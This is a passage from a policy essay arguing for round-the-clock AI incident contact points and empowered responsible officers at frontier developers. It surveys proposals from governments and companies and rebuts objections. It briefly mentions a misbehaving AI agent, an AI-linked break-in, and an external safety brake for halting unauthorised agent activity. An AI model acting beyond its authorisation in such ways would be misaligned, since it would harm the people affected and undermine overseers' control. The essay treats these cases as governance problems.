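GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. Several would improve the design above, especially those to cover near misses, include training and internal use, and specify which data developers must preserve. The brief also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and follow-up to make sure developers fix what went wrong. None of the seven includes a named officer or a contact line staffed at night. The proposals mainly concern learning from incidents and would fit well alongside a crisis channel.

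Britain is further behind. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered incidents like the one at Hugging Face (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November, *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps. The committee that produced that report also wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm, and has asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

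A convention would be the best place for the cross-border rules. A short agreement could require a permanent contact point in each country, as the nuclear convention does, and leave the harder arguments about testing and liability for later. Britain would not have to wait for it, because a desk in London could start next month by registering contact numbers from developers who volunteer them.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) comes closest to the government side of the design. It calls for national points of contact, secure channels for notices and responses, common fields for incident information, and cross-border exercises. For the most dangerous systems, it proposes an externally controlled safety brake that can pause or terminate unauthorised activity. It would also give every agent an accountable owner, which would help an inquiry trace responsibility, but an official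 calling at night would still need a single number for the company.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) draws on the Hugging Face break-in and proposes stronger monitoring, security and incident response. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (April 2026) quoted the company as wanting to "plug into" the channels that governments already use for cyber incidents. This makes sense for staffing, because cyber agencies already work at night. But Australia found that procedures designed for hackers do not suit a misbehaving AI agent, so the agencies' staff would need new training and a new reporting form.

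The US government has moved fastest. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. Developers can disclose immediately only if they know whom to call, so the most useful thing to publish would be a telephone number. The process should also specify how foreign governments will be warned, since Pentagon officials may not think first of foreign hospitals.

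### Objections

#### False alarms

A rule to call when in doubt will produce calls about events that turn out not to matter. Suppose ten developers each call once a week and each call takes the desk two hours. That makes 520 calls a year and just under three hours of work a day, which one person on shift can manage. The minor calls would also give both sides practice, as they do in the nuclear industry.

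A round-the-clock contact line would fail if it had to handle every kind of harm. Gomez and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This problem is serious but ongoing, so an office working normal daytime hours should monitor it. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators watch such harms for abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses.

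#### Leaks

A first message may describe a still-open route into a government server that criminals could use. The desk should therefore pass technical details only to the system's owner and the people fixing it, and record everyone who opens the file. Other governments would need to exempt the reports from public-records requests, as California does.

Companies also fear that candid reports will be used against them in court. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could find such a report as valuable as a safety engineer would. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report early and honestly. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

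Legal protection for the first report of an incident should be narrow, because broad immunity would let a careless developer escape the consequences by reporting first. Regulators could promise not to use that first message as evidence against the company or the person who sent it, while remaining free to investigate the incident from logs and other records. Concealing an incident should still carry the heaviest penalty.

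#### Cost to small developers

The $1.25 million cost of a full rota is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 12.5% for one with $10 million. Small developers should not have to keep a duty officer awake all night. They could pay a shared service to answer the phone, as chemical shippers do, and to handle authentication and the form. They would still need two or three of their own engineers on call with the power to halt a model, because the service could not do that.

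An exemption based on revenue alone would be a mistake, because a company that can pay for more than 10²⁶ computing operations can also pay an engineer to be on call overnight.

#### Political pressure

A politician who dislikes a model's output could use a direct line to the person who can halt the model to press for a shutdown. A government could also use the line to ask for favours, such as a look at a competitor's plans. Direct contact can also allow outside interference during an emergency. At Fukushima, an adviser in Tokyo told the plant's superintendent to stop cooling a reactor, and the superintendent had to pretend to obey so that he could keep cooling it.

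The rules should limit the line to incidents and drills. Officials could ask for facts or request a halt. An order would have to come in writing from a named official and state its legal basis. Both sides would record every call and keep the recordings for at least a year, much longer than the NRC's one month. A legislature or an independent auditor could then check a sample. These rules won't stop a determined president, but a duty officer could cite them when refusing and would have a record if the pressure continued.

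#### A named officer without power

In a June debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a member of the House of Lords called for "AI responsible officers across business". It would be easy to pass such a law and collect thousands of names without giving those officers real authority. Helios Airways had filled its accountable post on paper, but apparently without giving the holder control of the money.

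A narrower rule for frontier developers would work better. The officer should control the budget for monitoring and for the night rota, and have the right to speak to the board without the chief executive's permission. If the company refuses money the officer requested in writing, responsibility for the resulting gap should pass to whoever refused it. The monthly test call could show regulators a good deal about the officer's real power. If nobody answers at three in the morning, they can ask the officer why the post was empty and who refused the money to fill it.
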